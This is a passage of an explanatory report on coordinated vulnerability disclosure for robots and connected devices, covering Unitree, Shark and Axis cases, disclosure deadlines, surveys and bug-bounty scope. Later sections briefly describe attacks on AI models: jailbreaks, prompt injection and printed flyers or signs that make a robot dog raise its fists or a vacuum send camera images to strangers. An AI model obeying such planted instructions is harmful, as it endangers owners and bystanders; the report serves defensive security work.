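The researcher also has to stay available. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH can close a case if the reporter doesn't respond to three requests for more information. Manufacturers may also set conditions on the testing. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* page requires anyone who submits a report to agree not to put people at risk or disrupt robots they don't own.

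Companies generally acknowledge a report within one or two days, according to *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), a study for the industry's IoT Security Foundation. Consumer Reports recommends taking no more than a week. An acknowledgement shows only that the report has arrived. The company still has to triage it by checking whether the flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it and how urgent it is.

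### Agreeing on severity and checking the fix

Several modest flaws can combine into a serious attack, and scoring each one separately can hide this. In 2025 researchers published UniPwn, an attack that took full control of several Unitree robots over Bluetooth. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* lists the four flaws involved, with severity scores of 8.2, 7.3, 5.0 and 4.7. A company that fixed the flaws in order of score would leave those scored 5.0 and 4.7 until last. But AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a hacker group that can assign CVE identifiers, points out that a proper fix for the flaw scored 5.0 would have blocked the attack through the flaw scored 7.3.

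The report should therefore describe each flaw, the whole attack, and the worst physical harm the attack could cause. If the two sides still disagree about the score, they can publish both scores and continue with the repair.

Panesar and colleagues report that a fix usually takes 30 to 90 days, depending on severity. UBTECH aims to release patches within 90 days of confirming a flaw. The manufacturer should also check its other products, since robots from one company often share software. UniPwn, for example, worked on two models of robot dog and two models of humanoid.

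Retesting a fix is easy to skip when everyone wants to finish. Unitree told Laflamme on 30 December that it had released a fix for one of the Go2 flaws, but his final list of repairs gives a patch released eight weeks later. A quick test in December could have shown whether the earlier fix worked. If the researcher has no time or no longer has the robot, the manufacturer can ask another outsider to repeat the attack.

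Publishing a flaw lets owners find out whether they need to update and lets other manufacturers look for the same mistake. Many researchers also have a reason to follow the procedure because they want to present their work. According to Panesar and colleagues, the larger hacking conferences now require speakers to have gone through coordinated disclosure.

### When to bring in a coordinator

A coordinator is a third party, often a national response team, that passes reports between the researcher and the manufacturer. Researchers should consider using one if the manufacturer hasn't replied after several attempts through different channels. Consumer Reports waits two weeks for a first reply before it publishes its product ratings, and two weeks would also be a reasonable wait before asking a coordinator for help.

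A coordinator is useful from the start if the flaw is in a part that many manufacturers buy, such as a radio module. One researcher would struggle to find and contact them all, and the first company to release a fix could reveal the flaw to attackers while the others were still working on theirs. Researchers who fear a lawsuit may also prefer to have a coordinator contact the manufacturer for them.

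Coordinators usually can't force a company to fix a flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an advisory from Spain's INCIBE on three serious flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and watch its cameras without a password. INCIBE knew of no solution when it published the advisory, but operators learned from it that they should keep strangers off that network.

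Some organisations outside the manufacturer can also help a researcher get CVE identifiers. Laflamme first tried to reserve them for the Go2 flaws on 5 January 2026. He asked the security company VulnCheck on 20 February and received two within hours. He might have saved more than six weeks by asking a second organisation sooner.

### How many companies have a way to report

Consumer Reports has checked smart-home companies every year since 2024. Its researchers search the web for each company's name with the words "report a security vulnerability", then look through privacy policies, terms of service and forums. They also send each company a questionnaire, and a reminder after 15 days. *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, 2026) presents the latest results, from October.

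| | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies checked | 75 | 80 |
| Have a security contact | 65 (87%) | 69 (86%) |
| Have a formal disclosure policy | 51 (68%) | 53 (66%) |
| Answered the questionnaire | 52 (69%) | 25 (31%) |

Higginbotham reports that 84% of the companies had a contact for reporting flaws in 2026, which would be about 67 companies. But the article lists only 11 companies without one, which leaves 69 of 80, or 86%. The table uses the count from the list.

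Companies made most of their progress before 2025. In 2024, 21 of the 75 companies had no security contact, and in 2025 only 10 had none. The number rose to 11 in 2026 because three companies without a contact were new to the survey. Among the companies on the earlier list, it fell to eight. Higginbotham also describes growth in formal policies, but there were only two more than in 2025, and the sample was larger.

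The fall in replies is harder to interpret, because a company may ignore a consumer group's third questionnaire and still answer a researcher who has found a flaw. The fall also makes the rest of the survey less certain. Higginbotham found that many companies now respond to reports within three days, but that finding depends on what companies say about themselves, in their answers or published policies. Sending each company a real report and timing the reply would be a better test.

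Panesar and colleagues looked at far more companies and got a much lower figure. In 2025, 199 of 491 makers of connected consumer products (40.5%) had a public process for reporting flaws, up from 9.7% in 2018. Of the 199, 136 also told researchers how long to expect to wait.

### Why the two surveys differ

Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Consumer Reports' 86% includes any company with a dedicated security contact, while Panesar and colleagues required a published policy and a formal reporting system. The 66% of Consumer Reports' companies that have a formal policy is a fairer comparison, and it is still well above Panesar and colleagues' 40.5%.

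Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of companies. Consumer Reports follows a fairly stable list of mostly brands that American shoppers would recognise. Panesar and colleagues start from best-seller lists at retailers around the world, including search results on Amazon and AliExpress, and count each manufacturer once, so a small brand with one popular camera counts as much as Samsung.

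New companies also lower the average. The 2025 study added 68 manufacturers, and only 16 of them (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the other 423.

A second check by Panesar and colleagues supports this explanation. They looked at up to 15 of the most popular manufacturers at each of 15 retailers. At every retailer, more than 60% of these manufacturers had a policy. The share was above 80% at nine retailers and 100% at three British ones. The best-known products in large shops are therefore much like Consumer Reports' sample, and the low overall figure comes mainly from the many smaller brands.

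The dates may also matter, because Consumer Reports did its latest survey about a year later, after new European reporting rules had taken effect. Higginbotham suggests these rules may be why the makers of Genie garage doors and Orbit sprinklers added security contacts.

Neither survey separates AI devices from other connected products. Makers of robot vacuums seem to do fairly well, since Consumer Reports listed Ecovacs, iRobot and Shark among the companies with both a contact and a policy in 2025. A researcher who buys an unfamiliar brand of robot from an online marketplace is much less likely to find either.

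A company can also lose its reporting channel. Panesar and colleagues found five manufacturers, including the sprinkler company Rachio, that had a policy in 2024 but not in 2025. Rachio, which now belongs to another company, was also on Higginbotham's list of manufacturers without a contact in 2026.

### How the UniPwn reports failed

A manufacturer may publish an address for reporting flaws and still not act on the reports it receives. Unitree has dealt with several groups of researchers since 2025, with very different results.

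Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, two of the researchers behind UniPwn, first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to BeyondMachines, the researchers tried LinkedIn, the code-sharing site GitHub and numerous email addresses, and Unitree set up a security mailbox only after two weeks of discussion. The two sides talked about a possible reward but made little progress on the flaws. According to AHA!, Unitree indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years.

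IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree stopped responding to the researchers in July, while BeyondMachines reports that communication gradually declined and stopped in early September. The researchers published on 20 September, 129 days after their first message. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates still didn't repair the flaw described in its notice.

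The flaws may not have been the only reason for the breakdown. According to BeyondMachines, the researchers were also pressing Unitree about borrowing software from a university project and using encryption to hide that code. A company that stops answering questions about its licences might also neglect security reports in the same conversation. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting vulnerabilities separately from other complaints.

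Makris had also posted the robots' shared encryption keys on X in July, as IEEE Spectrum reported. Some of the information attackers needed was therefore public two months before the full disclosure. It isn't clear whether he posted the keys before or after Unitree stopped replying.

### How Unitree handled the G1 reports

In 2026, after about three months' work, Laflamme reported two attacks on the G1 robot. The Bluetooth attack relied on a Unitree cloud service that gave anyone with an account the secret key for any robot. Paganini reports that Unitree fixed this flaw in the cloud service about two months after learning of it.

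| | UniPwn, 2025 | Laflamme's G1 reports, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | No clear channel at first | An official programme, open since November 2025 |
| Unitree's replies | Stopped before publication | Continued, and Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal |
| Fixes before publication | None | The cloud service, in July |
| Reward | Discussed | $5,000, paid on 6 August |
| Publication | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
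| Firmware at publication | No fix | No confirmed fix |

In the 2026 case, owners had no confirmed firmware fix to install when Laflamme published. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* rates one of the flaws 8.7 and lists every version up to 1.5.2 as affected. The cloud repair had stopped the Bluetooth attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, but The Hacker News noted that someone who already had a robot's key could still attack over Bluetooth.

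Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, five days after publication. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked. The same article puts his total reward at $6,700, which suggests that Unitree paid him more after August.

### What changed at Unitree

The reporting programme is the most visible change, but it can't explain all of the improvement, which began in the two months after UniPwn became public. By the time Unitree opened the programme on 19 November 2025, it had already answered Laflamme's first message about the Go2 within a day and reproduced both flaws.

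Publicity is a plausible cause. UniPwn drew attention from the press and the US Congress while a British police force was testing a Unitree robot dog. Unitree was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might well ask about robots that strangers could take over. Laflamme thought the company was trying to win back researchers' trust. But Unitree was already planning the share sale when it ignored the UniPwn team, so the prospect of investors' questions hadn't been enough to make it respond.

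The researchers and the flaws also differed. Makris had previously found a backdoor in an older Unitree robot and distrusted the company, while Laflamme had no such history with it. Unitree's fastest repair in 2026 was to its own cloud service, where fixes are easiest. Neither attack had a confirmed firmware fix when the researchers published. Both attacks used the Bluetooth feature that connects a robot to Wi-Fi, so Unitree had not secured that feature in the year between them.

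Some researchers saw no improvement. On 26 February 2026, one day before Laflamme praised Unitree's security team, AHA! published another of Makris's findings, a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates that seems to affect all its current products. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that nobody had tried to tell the company, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". Unitree's programme had been running for three months by then, but the company got no chance to prepare a fix because of how it had treated earlier reports.

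Unitree became much more responsive within a year, but its record doesn't show which change caused the improvement or whether another company would respond the same way. To find out, researchers would need reply and repair times from several manufacturers, before and after each one opened a reporting programme.

### Robot makers' replies since 2017

IOActive has the longest record of how manufacturers respond to reported flaws. It sees little improvement, but the record is small. In 2017 its researchers found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from several manufacturers, including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH. Four of the six companies they contacted replied, but two of those never delivered the fixes they had promised. The record's 2026 entries are the three manufacturers whose robots the AI agent tested, including Hypershell.

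This evidence is too thin to show a trend. The three manufacturers in 2026 are different from those in 2017, and they sell consumer products, while some of the earlier ones make industrial arms. With samples of six and three, a single reply changes the result considerably. IOActive also sells robot security tests, so it benefits if manufacturers look careless.

UBTECH, one of the companies from 2017, has since adopted a disclosure policy with a target for repairs. The growth that Panesar and colleagues measured, from 9.7% to 40.5% of manufacturers in seven years, suggests that reporting channels have become much more common in consumer electronics generally. IOActive could still be right about repairs, since a company can publish an address long before it employs enough engineers to fix the flaws people report.

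### Axis and its camera software

Axis Communications, a Swedish manufacturer of surveillance cameras, shows how the procedure can work when a company has prepared for it. In 2025 Noam Moshe and colleagues at the security company Claroty found four vulnerabilities in Axis products. The most serious, whose severity Axis rated about 9 out of 10, let an attacker run software on the server that manages an organisation's cameras, and so control every camera connected to it.

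Security Management's *Latest Disclosure of Camera System Vulnerability Shows Evolution in Security Manufacturer's Relationship* reports that Axis responded almost immediately, and that its developers and security staff checked the report and agreed that it was serious. The company and the researchers set 11 July as the publication date. Axis released patches in May and June, and Moshe presented the work at a conference on 6 August. Customers therefore had several weeks to update before the flaws became public, whereas owners of the robots that UniPwn affected had no fix.

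Axis took years to reach this point. When a researcher found a serious flaw in one of its products in 2015, it had no formal way to receive reports, and the message reached the right people through contact details on its website. Axis has since gained the authority to assign its own CVE identifiers, so it doesn't have to wait for another organisation to assign them, as Laflamme did. After the 2025 report, its engineers also looked into why their development process had missed the flaws, which could prevent similar ones in later products.

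The account comes mainly from Axis and Claroty, and it reflects well on both. Axis also sells largely to organisations such as airports and government agencies, which can demand good security and pay for it. A company that sells cheap robot vacuums has less money for a security team, but it can still afford a security.txt file, a short policy and a named employee who reads the mailbox. Those measures would put it ahead of most manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues studied.

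Even at Axis, releasing a patch didn't end the risk. Claroty found more than 6,500 servers that exposed the vulnerable system to the internet, and it is unclear how many owners have updated. Wayne Dorris, who manages cybersecurity for Axis in the Americas, told Security Management that probably fewer had done so than should have. Makers of home robots can reduce this problem by installing updates automatically, as long as the robot is online and the update channel is secure.

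## Setting a date for publication

A researcher who has reported a flaw privately has to decide when to make it public. They can publish at once or wait until the manufacturer agrees. Many researchers choose a publication date when they send the report, and publish on that date even if the flaw is unrepaired. This choice determines the length of the disclosure window and can affect how quickly the manufacturer repairs the flaw.

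### Waiting, publishing at once or fixing a date

Waiting to publish a flaw keeps it from attackers who haven't already found it. But the manufacturer then has little reason to hurry a fix, because its customers don't know they are at risk. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let manufacturers set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

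Publishing a flaw immediately puts the most pressure on the manufacturer. It also lets owners protect themselves, for example by taking a robot off the internet. But attackers learn about the flaw at the same time, and many owners will never hear of it.

A fixed publication date gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw privately and a reason to finish before that date. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this mathematically. A planner acting for the public chooses how long to protect the manufacturer from disclosure, and the manufacturer responds by choosing how quickly to release a patch and how good to make it. The manufacturer has little reason to hurry if the period is too long, but if it is too short, it may release a poor patch or none before the flaw becomes public.

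The threat to publish works only if researchers carry it out, and doing so harms the users of a manufacturer that misses the date. Google Project Zero argues that this harm is very small, because the team usually publishes only one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument is weaker for robots, because a missing password may be all an attacker needs. The team itself notes that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that take little extra work, such as design flaws.

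### How 90 days became the custom

In 2013 Google usually gave companies 60 days to fix a flaw, according to The Verge Today's *Google to make critical zero day exploits public after 7 days*. Project Zero later settled on 90 days, and caused a dispute by exposing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed the deadline. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* reports that other researchers copied the team's rules until they became the unofficial standard for much of the security community.

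There is no technical reason for choosing exactly 90 days. Willis (2021) explained that Project Zero wanted a starting point most companies could meet and then planned to shorten it. He expected the deadline to be 84 days by 2022, but it was still 90 in 2026.

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a manufacturer has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. For example, if a company releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the company has asked for a grace period and will finish the patch by day 104. In that case, the team publishes the details on day 120. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

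Most companies meet these deadlines. Google Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Companies fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Many of these companies, such as Apple and Microsoft, have large security teams, so a small robot maker might do much worse.

Project Zero will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

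### The Shark vacuum flaw by date

The researcher tokay0, who found that credentials from one Shark vacuum worked on other people's, waited well over 90 days before publishing. Most of the dates below come from Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | tokay0 reports the flaw to SharkNinja |
| 12 March | 11 | SharkNinja acknowledges the report |
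| 27 April | 57 | SharkNinja tells him that the report is under review |
| 30 May | 90 | The customary deadline passes |
| 3 July | 124 | SharkNinja promises a completion date by 10 July |
| 10 July | 131 | The promised date passes |
| 13 July | 134 | tokay0 publishes |
| 20 July | 141 | SharkNinja fixes the flaw |

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) gives the date of the fix. On 21 July, Tom's Hardware added a statement in which SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability" and took privacy and data security very seriously. The statement didn't explain the delay. According to tokay0, the company had also played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw needed a CVE identifier. In its disclosure policy, SharkNinja promises researchers regular updates until it has resolved a flaw.

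Publication might have brought the fix forward by months or by a few days, or made no difference. SharkNinja hadn't produced a fix in 134 days of private contact, then did so within a week of publication. But it was already discussing a completion date ten days before publication, so it may have been close to finishing. Whatever work remained on 13 July took no more than a week.

There are also signs that the repair didn't need four and a half months. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) reports that another Shark vacuum with older firmware already had stricter cloud permissions. In February 2026, DJI had a similar problem with about 6,700 of its Romo vacuums and repaired it within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware. Tatar's *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (2026) reports that DJI sent out its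 patches automatically. However, SharkNinja had far more vacuums to avoid breaking, and the companies may differ in other ways.

For the week between publication and the fix, Shark vacuums had a publicly known flaw that their owners couldn't repair. tokay0 reduced the danger by withholding the attack code, and owners who heard about the flaw could disconnect their vacuums. If he had kept to 90 days, he would have published on 30 May, but this would have helped owners only if SharkNinja had then acted as quickly as it did in July.

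### Why repair times differ

A single deadline treats very different repairs alike.

| Where the flaw is | Who has to act | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions | The manufacturer | It narrows the permissions on its own servers and checks that its devices still work | Shark owners had nothing to install |
| Firmware | The manufacturer, then owners | It writes a patch, tests it on every affected model and sends it out, and each device installs it | Unitree took 113 days from the detailed report of the second Go2 flaw to the patch |
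| Chip | The chip maker, then device makers, then owners | The chip maker finds a workaround, device makers add it to their firmware, and each device installs it | Google allowed 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown |

An update can't fix some chip faults, because it can't change the circuits. The manufacturer then has to replace the part or limit what an attacker can do with it, for example by keeping shared secrets off the chip.

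Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists dates for 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and companies had fixed by 3 November. Linux kernel fixes took 7 to 31 days, and two Windows fixes took 8 and 19 days. Six fixes to graphics drivers, the software that lets an operating system use a graphics chip, took 84 to 101 days. Drivers are software, so a fault in the chip itself could take longer to fix.

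Those figures leave out what Willis (2025) describes as the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in other companies' products. For all six graphics drivers, the log lists as unknown the date on which the first user's device was protected. A robot maker that uses one of these graphics chips has to get the fix from the supplier, test it with its own motors and cameras, and send it to owners. If the disclosure period starts when the supplier releases the fix, the robot maker may have only 30 days to do this before the details are public.

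Project Zero has tried to help these companies by announcing within about a week that it has reported a flaw. It names the supplier, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. A robot maker that follows these announcements can ask its supplier about the fix months before publication. This helps only if the robot maker knows which chips and drivers its products contain and has someone to follow up.

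Google Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware as to software, but it reported extending 10 of 2,103 deadlines. The exceptions included Spectre, Meltdown and four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems. It allowed between 136 and 174 days for the Samsung flaws. The team acknowledges that old designs and procedures can make quick repairs very hard for hardware companies, but believes that its deadlines have led them to invest more in security.

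### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known attempt to measure how disclosure affects patching. It uses records from CERT/CC, an American coordinator, and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports, to compare how quickly companies released patches for public and non-public flaws. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, published in 2010, gives a similar result: the chance of a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

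Suppose a company that hasn't patched an unpublished flaw has a 1% chance of doing so each day. The patch would take 100 days on average. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.4%, the average wait would fall to about 42 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies patched flaws faster when the flaws were severe and when CERT/CC had handled them. The second finding supports asking a coordinator for help, although CERT/CC may have taken on flaws that companies would have fixed quickly anyway.

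The effect is large, but it comes from comparing flaws that researchers chose to publish with flaws they kept private. Researchers might publish because the company has ignored them, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. They might also publish when they expect a patch soon, which would make disclosure look more effective than it is. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's figures for 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw curves didn't fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. If researchers kept the most severe flaws private and companies hurried to fix those, the raw curves could hide a real effect. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between published and private flaws.

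Later research doesn't settle the matter. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) used a similar method to study what affects patch times more generally. Google Project Zero reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its updates. But Project Zero had no comparison group, and many companies improved their security over that period for other reasons.

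In a 2020 trial, Project Zero published every flaw on day 90 whether or not the company had already fixed it, so a company that patched early gave its users more time to install the patch. But Willis found no significant change in how quickly companies wrote patches. Companies may respond much more to the threat of having an unpatched flaw exposed than to an incentive that mainly benefits their users.

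None of this evidence is specific to robots, and the data behind the main estimate are more than twenty years old. Project Zero's move to deadlines of 60 and then 30 days will be a useful comparison, especially if the team keeps logging repair times for the same products.

### The dispute over shorter deadlines

A long disclosure window makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Critics of the customary 90-day window argue that, because of AI, someone else probably will. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a flaw, reported by the researcher Himanshu Anand, that let people buy expensive goods from an online shop for free. Ten others had reported it within six weeks. Someone who triages reports for a living described waves of duplicates arriving within days of a new find.

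Those ten people all told the shop, so they weren't the attackers Anand is worried about. But attackers can use the same AI tools. An attacker's chance of finding a flaw grows with the length of the window, following the same formula as testers' discoveries. The rates below are invented.

| How often an attacker finds the flaw, on average | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
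| Once a year | 8% | 22% |
| Once every 90 days | 28% | 63% |
| Once every 30 days | 63% | 95% |

A shorter deadline reduces this risk only if it makes the manufacturer release a patch sooner. Suppose a robot's firmware patch takes 80 days whatever the researcher does, and attackers find such flaws once every 90 days on average. With a 90-day deadline, there is a 59% chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the patch is released. With a 30-day deadline, the flaw is published 50 days before the patch, and any attacker can read about it during that time. But if the shorter deadline gets the patch out by day 30, the chance falls to 28%.

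Robot makers can reasonably object that 30 days is too short for the second of those outcomes. UBTECH's own target is 90 days. Software companies often take longer than 30 days too. In Google Project Zero's log, only 19 of the 57 repairs took 30 days or less, and 36 took 60 or less. The true shares are probably lower, because the count leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished. Six flaws had already passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of them were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. But all these companies were working to a 90-day deadline, and some might have finished sooner under a shorter one.

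Companies also told Willis they worried that details would come out before most users had installed the patch. AI makes this worry more serious because it helps attackers compare old and new software to find out what changed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anand used AI tools to build an attack from a published patch in 30 minutes. Waiting 30 days to publish the details wouldn't stop someone who can do that, and automatic updates would help more.

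The two sides may be thinking of different flaws. AI is best at finding flaws in code and online services, which companies can often repair quickly. Flaws that testers can find only with a physical robot will probably take others longer to rediscover, and many need a firmware update or a new part. The case for a 30-day deadline is therefore much stronger for a flaw in a cloud permission than for one in a chip.

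### AI companies' policies for flaws their models find

AI companies have themselves become some of the largest reporters of vulnerabilities, and their rules differ considerably.

| Policy | Time before publishing an unfixed flaw | When details follow a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | 90 days | After 45 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if severity is high or critical, 45 days otherwise | After 30 days |
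| Google's Big Sleep | 90 days | After 30 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | Usually only with the manufacturer's consent |

Anthropic announced its change on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Its reason is the same as Anand's, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). Anthropic will also go to a coordinator after 15 days without an answer, instead of 30.

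Under Anthropic's new rules, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a manufacturer that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic may adjust the deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for seven days. IT之家 reports that Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards. Robots aren't named as an exception, though some of their flaws might be complex enough to repair that they qualify for an adjusted deadline.

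The policy covers open-source software, and closed software only if Anthropic has permission to test it. It therefore won't usually apply to a robot maker's own firmware, but it can apply to open-source components in that firmware. Anthropic's public dashboard lists flaws in wolfSSL and dnsmasq, two open-source programs that many connected devices use. A robot maker might have to add a volunteer's patch to its firmware and send out the update within 30 days.

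OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publication. The company normally publishes only with the manufacturer's consent, but it can publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, the manufacturer can't be reached, or the manufacturer hasn't acted with enough care. Having no deadline suits hardware repairs that take a long time. But a manufacturer that keeps answering emails and never finishes the repair can't tell when OpenAI will publish without its consent, so it has less reason to hurry than it would with a fixed date.

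A deadline is also less effective when the reporter doesn't keep to it. In June 2026, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had left ten of its findings unpublished past its own 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix overdue serious flaws and announced that from 1 January 2027 it would publish those still unfixed.

Anthropic's leniency may have been sensible, because maintainers had far more reports than they could handle. According to its dashboard, by 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 (12%), though some of the reports were only days old. If a project has a hundred open reports, putting a 30-day deadline on each won't give it more people to fix them. The policy also commits Anthropic to agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, which may do more good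 than the deadline.

### Choosing a date for an AI device

A researcher who finds a flaw in a robot's cloud permissions could reasonably wait 30 days before publishing, and 14 more if the manufacturer names a release date for the fix. For firmware, 90 days to write the patch and 30 to install it is still a sensible default, since some robot makers plan their repairs around that schedule. A chip fault may need longer, but the researcher can ask for a plan with dates and have a coordinator warn the other manufacturers that use the chip. These periods are separate from any legal deadline for the manufacturer to notify the authorities.

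The researcher should also agree with the manufacturer on what would change the date. A second report of the same flaw is a good reason to publish sooner, because it shows that other people can find the flaw. Usually only the manufacturer knows about duplicate reports, so the researcher should ask in the first message to be told about them.

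## Running a bug bounty for an AI device

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. It gives researchers a reason to test a product they might otherwise ignore, but they also consider its terms. The manufacturer has to decide which flaws it will pay for and how much, what researchers must keep secret, whether it will promise not to sue them, who will check the reports and when it will pay.

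### Which flaws the bounty covers

A bounty's scope is the list of products and types of flaw it covers. Cloud services, apps and firmware are fairly easy to list because other companies have done so for years. Companies disagree much more about what to include for AI models.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. For each of three types of model flaw, the table shows how many of the policies that addressed it would accept reports of it.

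| Type of flaw | What the attacker does | Policies that address it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copies a model that the company wants to keep secret | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in something the model reads | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Jailbreaking | Gets a model to ignore its safety rules | 11 | 3 (27%) |

Each row covers so few policies that one company changing its policy would move a percentage by 7 to 10 points. The other vendors don't necessarily refuse such reports. For example, the maker of the code editor Cursor has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

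Piao and colleagues also chose their sample from product lists by the market research firm Gartner rather than from device makers. The lists cover things like large AI models, writing and coding tools, and platforms for data scientists. A few of the companies, such as Samsung and Apple, also sell devices, but the percentages can't be applied to makers of robot vacuums. A better guide for those companies is Panesar and colleagues' finding that 40.5% of connected-product makers had a public reporting process.

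Some reasons for excluding model flaws also make less sense for a robot. Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That may be true of a chatbot, but a jailbroken robot can hit somebody who never spoke to it. Another policy in the study accepts certain AI flaws only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. A robot maker could adapt this rule to accept flaws that let someone other than the owner use the model to cause harm.

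| What a researcher shows about a robot vacuum | Does the bounty cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One account can command other customers' vacuums | Yes, at the highest reward | The flaw exposes every unit |
| A printed sign makes the vacuum send camera images to a stranger | Yes | An outsider can invade the owner's privacy |
| The owner can get the voice assistant to swear | No, but the company takes the report by email | It affects only the person who asked |
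| The vacuum sometimes mistakes a sock for a cable | No, customer support handles it | There is no attacker |

These rules are only an example, but a researcher would know in advance from them that the flyer that made a robot dog raise its fists was worth reporting, because anyone can hold up a flyer.

### Why model flaws are hard to patch

A programmer can usually trace an ordinary flaw to a few lines of code. If a robot mower accepts commands without a password, the programmer adds a password check, and a tester confirms that the old attack no longer works. A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to trace because the behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, called weights, and no single weight contains the mistake.

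To fix the robot dog, its engineers could retrain the model on pictures of flyers it should ignore. They would then have to try other words, typefaces and angles, because an attacker can print a new flyer. They would also have to check that the dog still obeys its owner and recognises obstacles, since retraining can change behaviour that worked before. Afterwards they might know that flyers work in 2% of attempts instead of 60%, but not that the attack is impossible.

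Companies often say they keep model flaws out of their bounties because the flaws are hard to fix. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, says such problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Google warns in its own that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Five vendors excluded flaws that researchers can't reproduce reliably, and eight excluded those with no clear security impact.

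These are good reasons not to promise a complete repair by a certain date, but they don't justify refusing the report. The manufacturer can often limit the harm with ordinary software around the model, such as a separate controller that stops the robot dog from punching. If someone found a way past that controller, the manufacturer could patch it like any other software flaw.

The bounty needs extra rules for model flaws. It could require an attack to work in at least eight of ten attempts under stated lighting. It should also treat variations of one attack as a single flaw until the company releases a retrained model, so that a researcher can't claim a separate reward for each new flyer they print.

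### Sending one report to several companies

A robot maker may buy its model from another company, which may be the only one able to retrain it. Researchers often can't tell who supplied the model, so Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward reports about the model to its supplier or say which AI services they depend on.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a common form for reporting AI flaws. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms differed so much that a researcher who found the same flaw in several companies' models had to write each company's report from scratch. One form from MITRE, a non-profit that runs several public security catalogues, had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

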